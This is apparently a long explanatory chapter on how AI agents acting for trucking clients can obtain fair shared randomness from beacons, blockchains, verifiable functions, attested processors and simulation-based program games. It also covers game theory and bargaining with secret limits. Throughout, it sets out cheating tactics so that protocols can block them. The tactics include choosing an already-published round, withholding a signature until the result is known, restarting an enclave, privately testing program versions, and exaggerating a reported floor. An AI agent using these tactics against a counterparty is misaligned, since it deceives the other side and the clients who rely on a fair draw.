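The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a beacon that publishes 512 random bits every 60 seconds. *A Reference for Randomness Beacons* (Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues, 2019) specifies its format. Each message, called a pulse, carries a time, a signature and the hash of the pulse before it. If NIST replaced Monday's pulse on Tuesday, anyone who had saved the original would hold two conflicting signed versions.

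The signatures and hashes protect old pulses much better than future ones. Kelsey and colleagues describe how a corrupted beacon program could ignore its random number generators and instead encrypt a counter with a key that an accomplice also holds. The accomplice could then predict the values, which would look random to everyone else. The program could also prepare many versions of a pulse and publish the one with the desired output. With about a million signatures a minute, it could fix 20 bits of the output. Steering the slot requires fixing only one bit, which takes two tries on average.

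Insiders have rigged random draws. Verdict cites the Hot Lotto fraud, in which Eddie Tipton, a lottery association's security director, planted code that made the winning numbers predictable on certain dates.

Users can guard against one bad operator by combining two beacons. In the NIST format, each pulse contains the hash of a random value that the beacon reveals in its next pulse, so each beacon in effect commits to a value before revealing it. Kelsey and colleagues show that one honest beacon is then enough to stop the other from choosing the result. But a dishonest beacon can wait for the honest one's value and then skip its own pulse. The procedure tells users to abandon the attempt when this happens. If they then try again, the dishonest beacon gets a second chance, as A did when it blamed the connection, though the missing pulse would be public.

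NIST describes the service as a prototype. In *Interoperable Randomness Beacons*, NIST planned to finalize the specification by Kelsey and colleagues in 2022, but it was still a draft in January 2025.

### A threshold network: drand

drand is software that lets a group of organizations, called the League of Entropy, produce one random value together. It splits a signing key among many computers, or nodes, so that a set number of them, the *threshold*, must cooperate to sign. drand's *Cryptography* explains the scheme, which works as follows:

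1. During setup, each node picks a random secret and sends every other node a share of it. Each node adds up the shares it receives. The totals are shares of a combined secret key that no node has ever seen. The nodes also compute a public key that matches it.
2. In each round, every node hashes the round number to a point on an elliptic curve, multiplies the point by its own share and broadcasts the product, called a partial signature.
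3. Anyone can check the partial signatures and combine a threshold of them into a full signature, which equals the same point multiplied by the secret key.
4. Anyone with the public key can check the full signature. The random value is its hash.

A small example shows why every large enough group gets the same signature. Take three nodes with a threshold of two, and keep only remainders after division by 11. Let the secret key be 7, hidden in the line

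q(x) = 7 + 3x.

The nodes' shares are the line's values at 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 2 and 5. Suppose the round number hashes to 4. Each node multiplies its share by 4, and they broadcast 7, 8 and 9. Two points determine a line, so any two broadcasts are enough to find its value at 0. Nodes 1 and 2 get 2 × 7 − 8 = 6, while nodes 2 and 3 get 3 × 8 − 2 × 9 = 6. The secret key times the hash is 28, which is also 6 modulo 11. A node learns nothing about the key from its own share, because a line through one point can have any value at 0. With numbers this small, an onlooker could recover a share by division, but nobody knows a feasible way to do that on drand's curve.

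Each round number has only one valid signature, so after setup no group of nodes can steer the result. According to drand's *Security Model*, a threshold of colluding nodes could still compute every future value. They would leave no trace, because the values they computed would be the correct ones.

According to drand (2023), the threshold in October 2023 was 12 of 22 nodes, so 12 colluding nodes could predict the beacon and 11 nodes going offline would stop it. Raising the threshold makes prediction harder but stopping the beacon easier. drand's *Join us as a partner!* now describes the League of Entropy as 15 independent organizations, and the League's status page lists three mainnet services under one member, Protocol Labs. If some members run several nodes, fewer than 12 organizations could collude to predict the beacon.

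The League periodically gives its nodes new shares of the same secret key. The new shares do not work with the old ones, but if a threshold of past members had kept their shares from the same period, they could still reconstruct the key and predict today's values. The agents therefore also rely on past members having deleted their shares. A large quantum computer could compute the secret key from the public one without any shares.

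The service has been dependable. A June 2026 copy of the League of Entropy's status page showed no downtime over the previous 90 days, and the group's *Q1 Resharing ceremony and maintenance* lists further maintenance through the end of the year.

### Flipping the coin with a future round

To use a beacon, the agents have to fix everything about the flip before the value exists.

1. They write a statement that names the service, the future round, what each result means and what happens if the round doesn't appear.
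2. Both sign the statement and post their signatures to the warehouse's mailbox, with a deadline some minutes before the round.
3. They wait for the round and check its signature against the service's public key.
4. They hash the statement together with the random value, and the last bit of the result is the coin.

Kelsey and colleagues recommend hashing the statement, which gives two pairs of agents different coins even if they use the same round. To choose among more than two options, the agents can apply the remainder method to the whole hash. The hash is 512 bits long, which is enough to keep the bias below 1/2^128 for any list they could write down.

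Suppose the warehouse is in New York and the agents want a result at 7:00 on October 8, 2026, an hour before bookings close. They choose quicknet, a drand network that publishes every three seconds. drand's *Getting Started* gives the network's chain hash, which begins 52db9ba7, and the agents copy the full hash into the statement. The chain hash covers the network's public key, so nobody can later substitute another network.

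drand's *Concepts* gives the rule for finding the round:

round = ⌊(time − start time) / period⌋ + 1.

Rafflex, a raffle site that ties its draws to future quicknet rounds, gives the network's start time as 1,692,803,367, counted in seconds since the start of 1970. On the same count, seven o'clock in New York is 1,791,457,200. The difference is 98,653,833 seconds, or 32,884,611 three-second periods, so the agents name round 32,884,612. They agree that a last bit of 0 gives the slot to A and a 1 gives it to B, and both sign by 6:50. If the final hash ends in the hexadecimal digit 6, which is 0110 in binary, the last bit is 0 and A gets the slot.

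#### What goes wrong if the round is chosen late

Now suppose A proposes the round at 7:01 and picks one that has already appeared. The beacon publishes ten rounds every 30 seconds, and at least one of ten will almost certainly give A the slot. The value A sends B is genuine and its signature is valid, so checking the beacon doesn't reveal the cheat. If one round decides the next ten mornings, A can search the past hour's 1,200 rounds and has a 69% chance of finding one that gives it all ten.

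The statement's date is therefore as important as the beacon's signature. When users can't publish a statement in advance, Kelsey and colleagues recommend a standard time, such as noon on the first of the month, which leaves less room to search for a favorable result. Their draft also shows how easily a statement can contradict itself. In one example, the statement names the pulse of February 22, 2019, but the formula uses the pulse of July 4, 2018, so two agents who signed it could disagree about which result counts.

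A can also delay signing until it knows the result. If B sends its signed statement at 6:50, A can hold it until 7:00, read the result and sign only if it has won. B should treat the statement as void unless both signatures reach the mailbox before the deadline, and the agents need an earlier agreement that says who gets the slot if it is void.

#### If the round doesn't appear

When a stopped drand network restarts, it produces the rounds it missed, with the same values they would have had without the stop. The agents should therefore wait for their round if they can. If they switch to a newer one, anyone able to delay the network gets a second flip. The drand project describes an attacker who takes enough nodes offline that its own partial signature is the only one still missing. The attacker can then compute the value before anyone else and decide when to release it.

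The warehouse's deadline is eight, so the statement still needs a fallback, perhaps an ordinary hash-based flip at 7:50. Services can also shut down permanently. Douro Labs' *Deprecation Notice* announced that its randomness service would end on eight blockchains on August 15, 2026. Agents who sign statements months ahead need to name a replacement in case the service shuts down.

### A blockchain's own randomness

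Agents that already use a blockchain might take the coin from it. On Ethereum, computers called validators take turns proposing blocks, one every 12 seconds. Each block contains a signature from its proposer, and the network combines the signature's hash with a running random value by exclusive or. The proposer can't choose its signature, but it can skip its turn and leave the random value unchanged.

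Suppose the coin is the running value after a certain block, and A's client controls that block's proposer. The proposer knows the value so far and its own contribution, so it can compute the coin both with and without its block. A loses only if both results go against it. With control of the last two blocks, A can choose among four results by publishing both, either one or neither. In general, control of the last k blocks gives A 2^k results to choose from and a chance of winning of

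1 − (1/2)^(2^k).

| Final blocks A controls | Results to choose from | A's chance of winning | Average cost to B's client |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | $0 |
| 1 | 2 | 75% | $75 |
| 2 | 4 | 93.75% | $131.25 |

Controlling earlier blocks doesn't help A if an honest proposer comes last, because A can't predict that proposer's contribution. If A's client ran a random 10% of validators, A would win about 52.7% of flips, which would cost B's client about $8 a morning.

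A proposer that skips a block leaves a public gap and loses its reward. For the slot, that reward would have to exceed $300 to deter A. That is twice the deposit needed in the hash-based flip, because the proposer already knows that skipping will win.

One block can also decide many coins at once, so a proposer that would not give up its reward for one $300 slot might do so for 50 of them. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) describes how block producers already profit from seeing other users' orders first and placing their own just before or after them. The same firms might well manipulate a coin if it were profitable.

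### Random functions that come with a proof

A *verifiable random function* turns any input into a random-looking output that only the holder of a secret key can compute. The holder supplies a proof, which anyone can check with the public key. Each input has only one output that passes the check. According to drand, hashing its signatures amounts to such a function, with the key split among the nodes.

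A service that holds the only key can't choose the output for a given input, but it can compute the output early or refuse to reveal it. If A picks the input and has an accomplice at the service, the accomplice can test ten versions of A's request and tell A which one wins. Both agents therefore need to contribute to the input, and A must not be able to change its part after seeing B's.

A and B can also use the function without any service. A registers a public key once. Each morning, B sends a fresh random string, and A returns the output and proof. The last bit of the output is the coin. A can't change the output, which B can't compute without A's secret key. A doesn't need to make a new commitment every morning, provided B's strings were unpredictable when A chose the key. The agents should use a version whose output stays unpredictable even if A picks its key maliciously. RFC 9381, the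 internet standard for these functions, treats this property separately. A still sees the result first, so the agents also need a rule for what happens if A quits before revealing it.

### Delay functions that come with a proof

The delay function in the previous section required both agents to spend a minute computing the coin. A *verifiable delay function* adds a short proof, so one machine can do the slow work and everyone else can check the result almost at once.

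The usual slow step is to square a number repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after division by a large number N. For example, if N is 77, squaring 2 three times gives 4, then 16, then 256 (2 to the power of 8), which leaves a remainder of 25. The proof below comes from Benjamin Wesolowski.

The checker now picks a random prime, say 3. Dividing the exponent 8 by 3 gives 2 with a remainder of 2. The prover sends 2² = 4 as its proof, and the checker computes

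4³ × 2² = 256,

which again leaves 25. With a billion squarings, the exponent becomes 2 to the power of a billion, but the checker needs only its remainder after division by the prime, which is quick to find. In practice, the prime is large and comes from a hash of the input and result, so the prover cannot prepare for it.

Anyone who knows the factors of N can skip the squarings. If N is 77, someone who knows its factors, 7 and 11, can replace any exponent with its remainder after division by 6 × 10 = 60. Whoever generates N must therefore forget the factors, or the agents must use a number system in which nobody knows such a shortcut. The agents must also trust that nobody has a much faster machine.

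A delay function would take away the last proposer's choice if it were applied to Ethereum's running value. If computing the coin takes two minutes and the proposer has 12 seconds, the proposer would need a machine ten times as fast to know whether to skip its block. Delay functions could also improve on drand, which cites a 2025 talk by the cryptographer Joseph Bonneau for the claim that no beacon can do better than drand without them. For example, if the agents include fresh random strings of their own in the input, a delay longer than the gap between signing and publication would keep even a colluding threshold of nodes from knowing the coin in time.

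### Quantum randomness that others can check

Two papers in *Nature* in 2025 reported random numbers that come with evidence of being unpredictable, so users don't have to trust the device that made them.

Liu, Shaydulin and colleagues sent randomly chosen quantum circuits over the internet to a 56-qubit quantum computer built by Quantinuum. They required answers within a few seconds, which is too little time for ordinary computers to imitate them. Supercomputers then checked a sample of the answers at 1.1 × 10^18 operations per second. The team certified 71,313 bits of entropy, a measure of unpredictability, against a restricted class of attackers. The certificate convinces whoever chose the circuits. If A chose them, B would still have to trust that A hadn't given them to the quantum computer's operator early, and the checking would cost far more than the slot.

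Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues instead built a public beacon, the University of Colorado Randomness Beacon. They measured pairs of entangled photons at two stations too far apart for light to pass between them during a measurement. The results matched each other more closely than any results fixed in advance could, which shows that they were unpredictable even if the equipment was faulty or rigged. The system then turned them into uniform bits and recorded each step in linked hash chains held by separate organizations, so that later changes could be detected. In the first 40 days, 7,434 of 7,454 attempts (99.7%) succeeded, each producing 512 bits. NIST lists the beacon among its related projects.

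This beacon requires less trust in its physical source than any other service here. It makes roughly one attempt every eight minutes, which is fast enough for the slot. But the agents still depend on people to publish the values on time, and they must sign their statement before the measurement.

### Processors that vouch for a program

A and B could also write a small coin-flipping program and run it on a machine that neither can tamper with. Some processors from Intel and AMD can run a program in a protected area of memory that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The processor hashes the program and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. This signed statement is called *remote attestation*. B checks the manufacturer's certificate, confirms that the hash matches the agreed program's, and then sends its random string over an encrypted connection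 that ends inside the protected area.

Unlike a beacon, such a machine can work on secret inputs. In principle, attestation could also show B which program A itself is running, though not that the program is honest.

Even if the protection works, the machine's owner can still restart it. If the program draws a new coin each time it starts, A can keep restarting it until A wins and pass on only that result. The program should instead compute the coin from the signed session record, using a verifiable random function whose key stays inside the machine, so that restarting gives the same result.

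In autumn 2025, three teams showed that someone with physical access can defeat the protection cheaply. All three attacks used a small device placed between the processor and its memory, and relied on the processor encrypting the same data at the same address the same way each time. *Battering RAM* used a device that cost about $50 to get around protections in both Intel and AMD servers. *WireTap* extracted an Intel machine's attestation key with equipment that cost less than $1,000. *TEE.fail* extended this kind of attack to newer servers with DDR5 memory, again for less than $1,000. Intel and AMD responded that their designs do not aim to stop such physical attacks.

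A can use a stolen attestation key to sign a false statement that the agreed program is running, and B's check would still pass. The statement therefore no longer protects B from anyone who has had physical access to the machine, or to any other machine whose key B would accept. It may still protect B from an attacker who can reach the machine only over a network.

If A hosts the machine, B must again rely on A's word. Rigging every flip gains A's client $150 a morning on average, so $1,000 of equipment would pay for itself in seven mornings. If the warehouse hosts it, attestation can still show that the machine's software hasn't changed, but both agents must trust the warehouse to guard the hardware and refuse keys from anywhere else.

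### Rules for choosing

The table compares the candidates by who could break each property and what the agents would be able to see.

| Source | Who could know the coin early | Who could steer it | Who could stop it | What would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST beacon | The operator | The operator | The operator | Rewritten or missing pulses, but not discarded drafts |
| drand | A threshold of nodes | Nobody after setup | Enough nodes to leave fewer than the threshold | A halt, but not early knowledge |
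| Ethereum's running value | The last proposers | The last proposers, by skipping blocks | A large share of validators | Skipped blocks |
| One verifiable random function | The key holder | The key holder with whoever sets the input | The key holder | A missing or false proof |
| Verifiable delay function | Anyone with a much faster machine or a shortcut | The same, if it can still change or withhold an input | Nobody, if anyone can run it | A false proof, but not a faster machine |
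| Attested processor | Anyone who has broken into the hardware | The same | The machine's owner | Often nothing |

The agents should first consider what A could gain by cheating and whom it would have to corrupt. For a $300 slot, nobody is likely to bribe a dozen drand operators, so a signed statement naming a future round is enough. But if thousands of agents use the same round, a briber could profit from all their coins, so the total stake matters more than the value of one slot. Sun and colleagues point out that a mediator can take bribes without risk if no agent can prove that it cheated. If two services look equally honest, the agents should prefer the one whose misconduct would leave signed evidence.

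For larger stakes, the agents can mix the beacon with their own random strings. Each agent commits to a string before the round, and the coin is the last bit of a hash of the two strings, the statement and the beacon's value. Someone who corrupts only the beacon then can't choose the result, provided the agents reveal their strings at the right time.

With drand, the danger is that someone could learn a round's output early, so the agents should open their strings *before* the round. They might commit by 6:45, open by 6:50 and use the 7:00 round. If drand is honest, neither agent knows the result when it opens, so neither has a reason to quit, even if nobody knows which result each side wants. If A has secretly bought a threshold of nodes, it still has to commit without knowing B's string. But A could learn the result once B opens and refuse to open its own string, so whoever misses the 6:50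 deadline should lose the slot.

A single operator such as NIST could steer the result. If the agents opened their strings before the pulse, a corrupt operator could see both and pick a pulse that gave the result it wanted. The agents should instead commit by 6:45, wait for the 7:00 pulse and open by 7:50. The operator then can't aim for a result, because it doesn't know B's string. But the last agent to open will know who has won before it opens, and might refuse to open if it has lost. The scheme therefore depends more on the rule that a quitter loses, which works only if both agents are known to want the slot.

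## Using a shared coin to cooperate

The warehouse enforces the result of the slot flip, because only one truck can unload at nine. Often nobody enforces a coin's result, and each agent can ignore it. A shared coin can still be worth money, because each agent may do best by following the result if it expects the other to do the same.

Suppose the two trucks have to meet at either the north yard or the south yard to swap trailers. If they meet in the north, A's client gains $200 and B's client gains $100. If they meet in the south, A's client gains $100 and B's client gains $200. If they go to different yards, neither client gains anything. Game theorists write these payoffs as (2,1) for north, (1,2) for south and (0,0) otherwise.

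If the agents choose independently and neither yard is the default, in equilibrium each goes to its own favorite yard two-thirds of the time. B then expects 1/3 × $200 from going south and 2/3 × $100 from going north, or about $67 either way. The trucks meet only four times in nine. With a shared coin they always meet, and each client gains $150 on average. If the coin picks the north, B gets $100 by going there and nothing by going south alone, so B follows the coin without being forced to.

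Quitting is also less of a problem here. If A sees that it has lost and goes silent, B can drive to the south yard anyway, and A does best by following. B only has to refuse a rerun, because a rerun would be worth $150 to A on average, compared with $100 for following B.

A team that faces an opponent can gain even more from a shared coin, provided the opponent can't see it. *Dicey Games*, by Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini, describes a game in which three teammates and an opponent, the Devil, say heads or tails at the same moment. The team wins if all four choices match. Its chance of winning is 1/8 if its members randomise independently and 1/2 if they share a source of randomness. A public beacon would be useless to them, because the Devil could read it and say the opposite.

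Shared randomness also helps agents that want the same thing but measure it slightly differently. Suppose meeting in the south is worth $150 to each client, while the value of meeting in the north depends on traffic. The agents estimate that value separately, can't share their estimates, and differ by up to $1. If each goes north whenever its estimate is above $150, they will often miss each other when the true value is close to $150. Making each agent gradually more likely to go north as its estimate rises doesn't help, because at some point each goes north half the time, and two independent choices then differ half the time. *Buridan’s ass in coordination games* shows that independent randomness cannot solve a simple set of games like this, while shared randomness can. For example, each agent could go north if its estimate is above a shared cut-off, drawn at random between $140 and $160.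 They would miss each other only if the cut-off fell between their estimates, which happens at most one time in 20.

### When the advice has to stay private

Sometimes another kind of coin works better than one that both agents can see. Suppose each agent can send one truck or two to a crowded yard. If both send one, each client earns $600. If only one agent sends two, its client earns $700 and the other client earns $200. If both send two, the yard jams and neither client earns anything. This is the game of Chicken.

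If the agents choose independently, the even-handed equilibrium is for each to send one truck two times in three. The yard then jams one time in nine, and each client earns $467 on average. A public coin that decides which agent sends two trucks prevents the jams, but each client then averages only $450. No other public coin gives both clients more than $467, because once both agents have seen the coin, they have to play one of the game's three equilibria: the two unequal outcomes and the independent mix.

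A mediator who advises each agent privately can do better. The mediator picks one of three pairs with equal probability: both send one truck, only A sends two, or only B sends two. It then tells each agent only how many trucks that agent should send. If both follow the advice, each client earns ($600 + $700 + $200)/3 = $500 on average.

Both have good reason to follow it. If the mediator tells A to send two, A knows that B will send one, so A earns $700 by obeying and $600 by disobeying. If the mediator tells A to send one, B is equally likely to send one or two, so A expects $400 from obeying and $350 from sending two. The advice must stay private, because if A could see that B was told to send one truck, A would always send two.

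Robert Aumann called such an arrangement a *correlated equilibrium*. It is a probability distribution over pairs of actions such that each player does best by following its private advice, as long as the other does too. Let γ(a, b) be the probability that the mediator advises A to do a and B to do b, and let u(a, b) be A's payoff. Then for every piece of advice a that A might receive, and every alternative a′,

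Σ γ(a, b) u(a, b) ≥ Σ γ(a, b) u(a′, b),

where both sums run over B's actions b. The same must hold for B. In a Nash equilibrium, the more familiar kind, the two agents' actions are independent. A public coin gives a mixture of Nash equilibria.

The mediator can raise the average payoff by advising both agents to send one truck more often. If it does so in half of all draws and recommends each unequal pair in a quarter, each client earns $525 on average. An agent advised to send one truck then expects the same payoff whether or not it follows the advice. *Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk*, by Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen, uses the same game and gives $525 (21/4 in its units) as the best equal payoff.

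### Replacing the mediator

If A and B have no mediator they trust, they might try to produce the private advice by exchanging messages. Imre Bárány proved that if two players have unlimited computing power, talking gives them only what public coins would, which in the crowded yard is at most $467 each. Dodis, Halevi and Rabin proved in *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem* (2000) that two players with bounded computing power can get the payoffs of any correlated equilibrium by talking before they act, provided secure two-party computation is possible.

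For a short list of pairs, such as the three above, their protocol works as follows.

1. A shuffles the list, encrypts each agent's half of every pair separately and sends the result to B. A adds a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces B that the list is a shuffle of the agreed pairs and reveals nothing else.
2. B picks one pair at random. It re-encrypts A's half, so that the ciphertext looks new but contains the same advice, and sends it back with a proof that it came from the list.
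3. A decrypts it and learns its own advice. A then opens B's half of every pair, in the shuffled order, and B checks each one against the ciphertext it received earlier.
4. B reads its advice at the position it picked.

A cannot tell which pair B picked, because the re-encryption hides it. B sees its own half of every pair, but it already knew these would be one, one and two in some order. If B is advised to send one truck, that advice appears in two of the pairs, so B cannot tell whether A was advised to send one truck or two. To make a pair twice as likely, the agents list it twice, so the $525 arrangement needs a list of four pairs.

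The whole exchange takes five messages. With n pairs and security parameter k, it needs about 1.5nk re-encryptions, or 576 for three pairs at k = 128. An ordinary coin flip is the special case where both halves of each pair are the same and need no secrecy.

A reads its advice before B does and could then quit. Dodis and colleagues have B respond by holding A to its *minmax* payoff, the lowest that B can force on A. In the crowded yard, B sends two trucks, and A can then earn at most $200. A's less favorable advice is still worth $400 to it, so A loses money by quitting. Cleve's theorem still applies to the protocol, so A could bias the outcome by quitting, but it has no incentive to do so.

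### Threats an agent would not carry out

B is willing to punish A in the crowded yard because B's favorite outcome is to send two trucks while A sends one. In other games, punishing a quitter also hurts the punisher, so the quitter may not believe the threat. *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* (Gradwohl, Livne and Rosen, 2010) shows how to avoid such empty threats for arrangements that a public coin could produce. The players respond to a quitter by playing the Nash equilibrium that is worst for it, which is a believable threat because no player gains by deviating alone from a Nash equilibrium.

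Hubáček and colleagues showed that players can reach a correlated equilibrium without empty threats only if every piece of advice is worth at least as much to its recipient as that player's worst Nash equilibrium. The crowded yard meets this condition, since $400 is more than $200. But they constructed games, with four or more actions per player, where some correlated equilibria that both players would prefer do not meet the condition. No protocol can produce those payoffs without an empty threat.

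The construction gives both players a safe option that pays $480 each, and both taking it is the game's only Nash equilibrium. Suppose the advice is worth $500 to each player on average, but one piece of advice is worth only $400 to B. If B receives that advice, it wants to cancel the arrangement. It can do so, even after A has received its own advice, by sending A its complete record of the protocol. The record reveals B's advice to A, and without that privacy the only stable outcome is the safe option. Delivering both pieces of advice at once doesn't prevent this, because B can still send its record afterward.

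Hubáček and colleagues also found that one-way functions are necessary and sufficient for reaching every payoff that a public coin could give. For a version of Chicken with payoffs (15,15), (21,6), (6,21) and (0,0), they proved that reaching 14 each, the average when the first three pairs are equally likely, requires oblivious transfer. They conjecture that every payoff a public coin could not give also requires oblivious transfer.

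### Programs that run each other

No mediator can get A and B to send one truck each every morning, because either could earn $100 more by sending two. They can reach that outcome, worth $600 each, in a *program game*. Each player submits a program that takes the source code of the other players' programs as input and then acts for the player. Submitting a program commits the player, provided something makes the player stick to it.

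A could submit a program that sends one truck if B's program is identical to it, and two otherwise. If B submits the same program, each client earns $600; otherwise, B's client earns at most $200. Moshe Tennenholtz proved in 2004 that programs of this kind can sustain any payoffs that the players could reach by acting independently, as long as each player gets at least its minmax. Such results are called *folk theorems*. But the programs are brittle. If B's developer renames a single variable, the programs no longer match, both agents send two trucks, and the yard jams.

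It is more robust for A's program to run B's and see what it does. If both programs always did this, each would simulate the other simulating it, and so on forever. Caspar Oesterheld's solution was for each program to cooperate unconditionally with a small probability ε, say 10%, and otherwise simulate the other and copy its action. Two such programs always send one truck each, and the chain of simulations ends after nine on average. Simulation also works on a neural network that nobody can interpret, although either A needs a copy of B to run, or both need a host they trust.

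This method fails with three players. If each program simulates both of the others 90% of the time, every program starts 1.8 simulations on average, so the number of simulations usually keeps growing. The process ends only one time in nine.

#### The version with shared random numbers

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solve this by giving all programs the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the sequence begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.81, 0.04. The count is three, so each program simulates three earlier rounds:

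1. For round one, it runs all the programs on the sequence starting at 0.04. They count zero, so they act without simulating anything.
2. For round two, it runs them on the sequence starting at 0.81. They count one, and respond to what happened in round one.
3. For round three, it starts the sequence at 0.35. They count two, and respond to both earlier rounds.
4. It then chooses its real action in response to all three rounds.

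The programs all have the same count, so they all stop. A simulated program cannot detect that it is in a simulation, because its shortened sequence looks like any other. The players are in effect playing a repeated game that ends with probability ε after each round, so programs can punish a player for what it did in earlier rounds.

The programs should store their simulation results. With three players and a count of three, there are only nine different simulations, but a program that didn't store the results would run 63. Without storage, the expected running time is infinite when ε is below 1/2.

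Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem showing that these programs can sustain any average payoffs the players could reach with a shared coin, as long as each player gets strictly more than its minmax. These payoffs include $600 each in the crowded yard and $150 each at the trailer swap, where the shared numbers also serve as the coin that picks the yard.

#### What simulation cannot do without them

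Without shared random numbers, each program has to draw its own. Cooper and colleagues illustrate the resulting loss with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If one defects while the others cooperate, the defector gets 14 and the others get nothing. The other two can stop a defector only if both hire lawyers, which leaves all three with 9.

With shared random numbers, the programs can sustain full cooperation. Without them, a pirate can submit a program that defects three times in four and acts the same way in all the rounds that any one opponent simulates. Each opponent's simulations therefore show either a defector or an honest pirate, depending on that opponent's own random numbers. Each opponent hires a lawyer at most three times in four, and both hire one at most nine times in 16. The cheat gets 10.75 pieces on average. If the other two punish it by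 defecting instead of hiring lawyers, it still gets about 10.66.

More elaborate simulations don't help. Cooper and colleagues considered all programs that use their opponents' code only by running it and don't punish anyone by running forever. A program's random numbers determine how many layers of simulation it runs, and it can detect a defection only if it runs more layers than the defector. Let t be the largest number such that pirate 1 runs at least t layers at least three quarters of the time, and suppose pirate 1 defects whenever it runs that many. To deter this, pirate 2 must run at least t + 1 layers at least three quarters of the time. But then pirate 2 could defect whenever it runs that many, and to deter it, pirate 1 must run at least t + 2 layers at least three quarters of the time. This contradicts the choice of t, so the pirates cannot sustain full cooperation.

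In some games, agents can cooperate without shared random numbers. Oesterheld's programs do so in the two-player crowded yard. Cooper and colleagues also prove a folk theorem that doesn't require shared randomness, for games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate effects, one from each player's action.

Simulating an opponent's program twice can also discourage cheating. In one example, player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2, who receives double and can keep all $6 or return $4. Suppose player 1's program sends the money if a single simulation of player 2 returns the $4. Player 2 can then keep everything a quarter of the time and average $2.25, compared with $2 from always returning the $4. If player 1 runs two simulations with separate random numbers and requires both to return the money, player 2 no longer gains by cheating.

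### A player with private dice

A simulation may show how likely each action is without predicting which one the opponent will take. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies this case with an investor, Alice, and a robot that acts for Bob. If Alice lends Bob $100,000 and the robot cooperates, Alice and Bob each make $20,000. If the robot defects, Bob takes the $100,000. Alice can also decline to lend, and she does so when she has no way to check the robot.

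Suppose Alice can pay $2,000 to simulate the robot, but the robot draws its actions from a source that she can't predict. Bob has no reason to submit a robot that always cooperates, because once Alice has paid for the simulation, she will trust one that cooperates 83.5% of the time. Trusting that robot earns her $200 on average, which doesn't cover the $2,000 fee, so she won't pay it, and she walks away as before. If the simulation could predict the robot's actual choice, the game would have an equilibrium where both make a profit.

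The same problem arises in any game where the robot sees Alice's choice before acting. But Kovařík and colleagues found other games where this weaker kind of simulation helps. Suppose Alice can choose partial trust, which pays each side $10,000 if the robot cooperates and costs her only $25,000 if it defects. If the robot cooperates less than about 88% of the time, Alice switches from full to partial trust, and Bob loses money. Bob therefore mostly submits a robot that cooperates slightly more often than that, and if the simulation is cheap enough, both profit. Simulation can also help when the players have to coordinate as well as trust each other.

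Predicting every choice can even be harmful. If Bob has to protect his profits with a password, a simulation that reveals his random numbers also reveals the password, so he may refuse to deal. Kovařík and colleagues describe games where simulation helps only if the robot's random numbers stay private. They also prove that deciding whether simulation improves a game is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method that works for every game.

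Cooper and colleagues' programs penalise the use of private random numbers. If a simulated program reads its private numbers, the other programs receive only a mark showing that it did so, which they can treat as a defection. This works when the shared sequence provides all the randomness the players need.

### Two transparent agents with nothing random

A and B need a source for the shared sequence. Suppose they can read each other's entire program and predict everything the other will observe, so neither has anything the other would find random. They still want to flip a coin for the nine o'clock slot. A commitment wouldn't help, because B could work out A's nonce from A's code.

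One proposal is to use the digits of computable numbers. Each agent picks a number, such as √2 or π, and a position so far along that neither agent has computed the digit there, so the digit is effectively random to both. They then compute both digits, and A takes the slot if both are odd or both are even.

The proposal works if only the agents might cheat. If A's program computed B's digit before choosing its own, B would find that step in the code and refuse to take part, assuming B could fully understand the code.

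It fails if A's designer saw B's finished program before completing A. The designer can write several versions of A, none containing dishonest code, run them all against B in private, and release one that wins. As a simple example, suppose B always picks the seventh decimal of π, which is 6. If A picks the tenth decimal of √2, which is 3, B takes the slot. B also wins if A uses √3, which gives 5. But if A uses √5, which gives 4, A takes the slot. When B reads that last version, it sees a program that picks a digit without knowing the digit's value. B could easily spot a program that simply claimed the slot, but nothing in this one shows that the designer discarded two others.

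Each version wins half the time, so the designer rarely needs more than a few. Making the digits expensive to compute doesn't help much. Each extra try is worth $150 to A's client, so a single computation would have to cost more than that to deter the designer. The honest agents also have to run the computation at least once, which would use up half the slot's value.

B could prevent the designer from choosing among versions by accepting only an exact copy of its own program with a different client's name. The two copies could then hash the question they are deciding and use the last bit as their coin. But whoever words the question could try different wordings until the coin favors them, since "the 9:00 slot" and "the nine o'clock slot" have different hashes.

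The search is impossible only if each designer has to fix its program before seeing the other's. To ensure this, both designers could put a long random string in their programs, publish hashes of the code, and then exchange the code. The coin would be the last bit of a hash of both programs. This is the ordinary commit-and-reveal coin flip, which the designers do before the agents meet. It uses outside randomness that the agents in the puzzle don't have.

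## Reaching and carrying out a deal when each side's limits are secret

In the trailer swap and the crowded yard, both agents knew what every outcome was worth to both clients. When they negotiate a price, each agent knows only what a deal is worth to its own client, and it usually gains by hiding that.

Suppose a truck belonging to B's client breaks down, and A's client has a spare truck that could carry the load. A's client won't do it for less than $910, its floor. B's client won't pay more than $1,000, its ceiling. Any price in between benefits both clients, and their combined gain is $90. The agents could each send their limit to an arbiter that sets the price by a fixed rule. If the rule splits the difference, the price is $955 and each client gains $45. Cognizant's arbiter would choose the same price, because the Nash bargaining solution is an even split when the agents are only dividing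 money.

A can do better by reporting a floor of $980. The arbiter then sets the price at $990, which gives A's client $80 and B's client $10. A commitment wouldn't stop this, because it only fixes what A reports. A proof that the arbiter applied the rule correctly wouldn't stop it either, because the arbiter did apply the rule correctly. Only the risk of losing the deal holds A back. If B's ceiling had been $970, the false report would have cost A's client a $30 gain.

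### What secrecy costs

How much A should exaggerate depends on what it believes about B. Suppose each limit is equally likely to lie anywhere between $800 and $1,100, independently of the other, and A expects B to report honestly. If A raises its report s by a dollar, its client gains 50 cents whenever the deal still goes through, but loses about s − $910 if B's ceiling lies within that dollar. These balance when

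0.5 × (1,100 − s) = s − 910,

so A should report about $973. With B's honest $1,000, the price is about $987, and B's client keeps only $13 of the $90.

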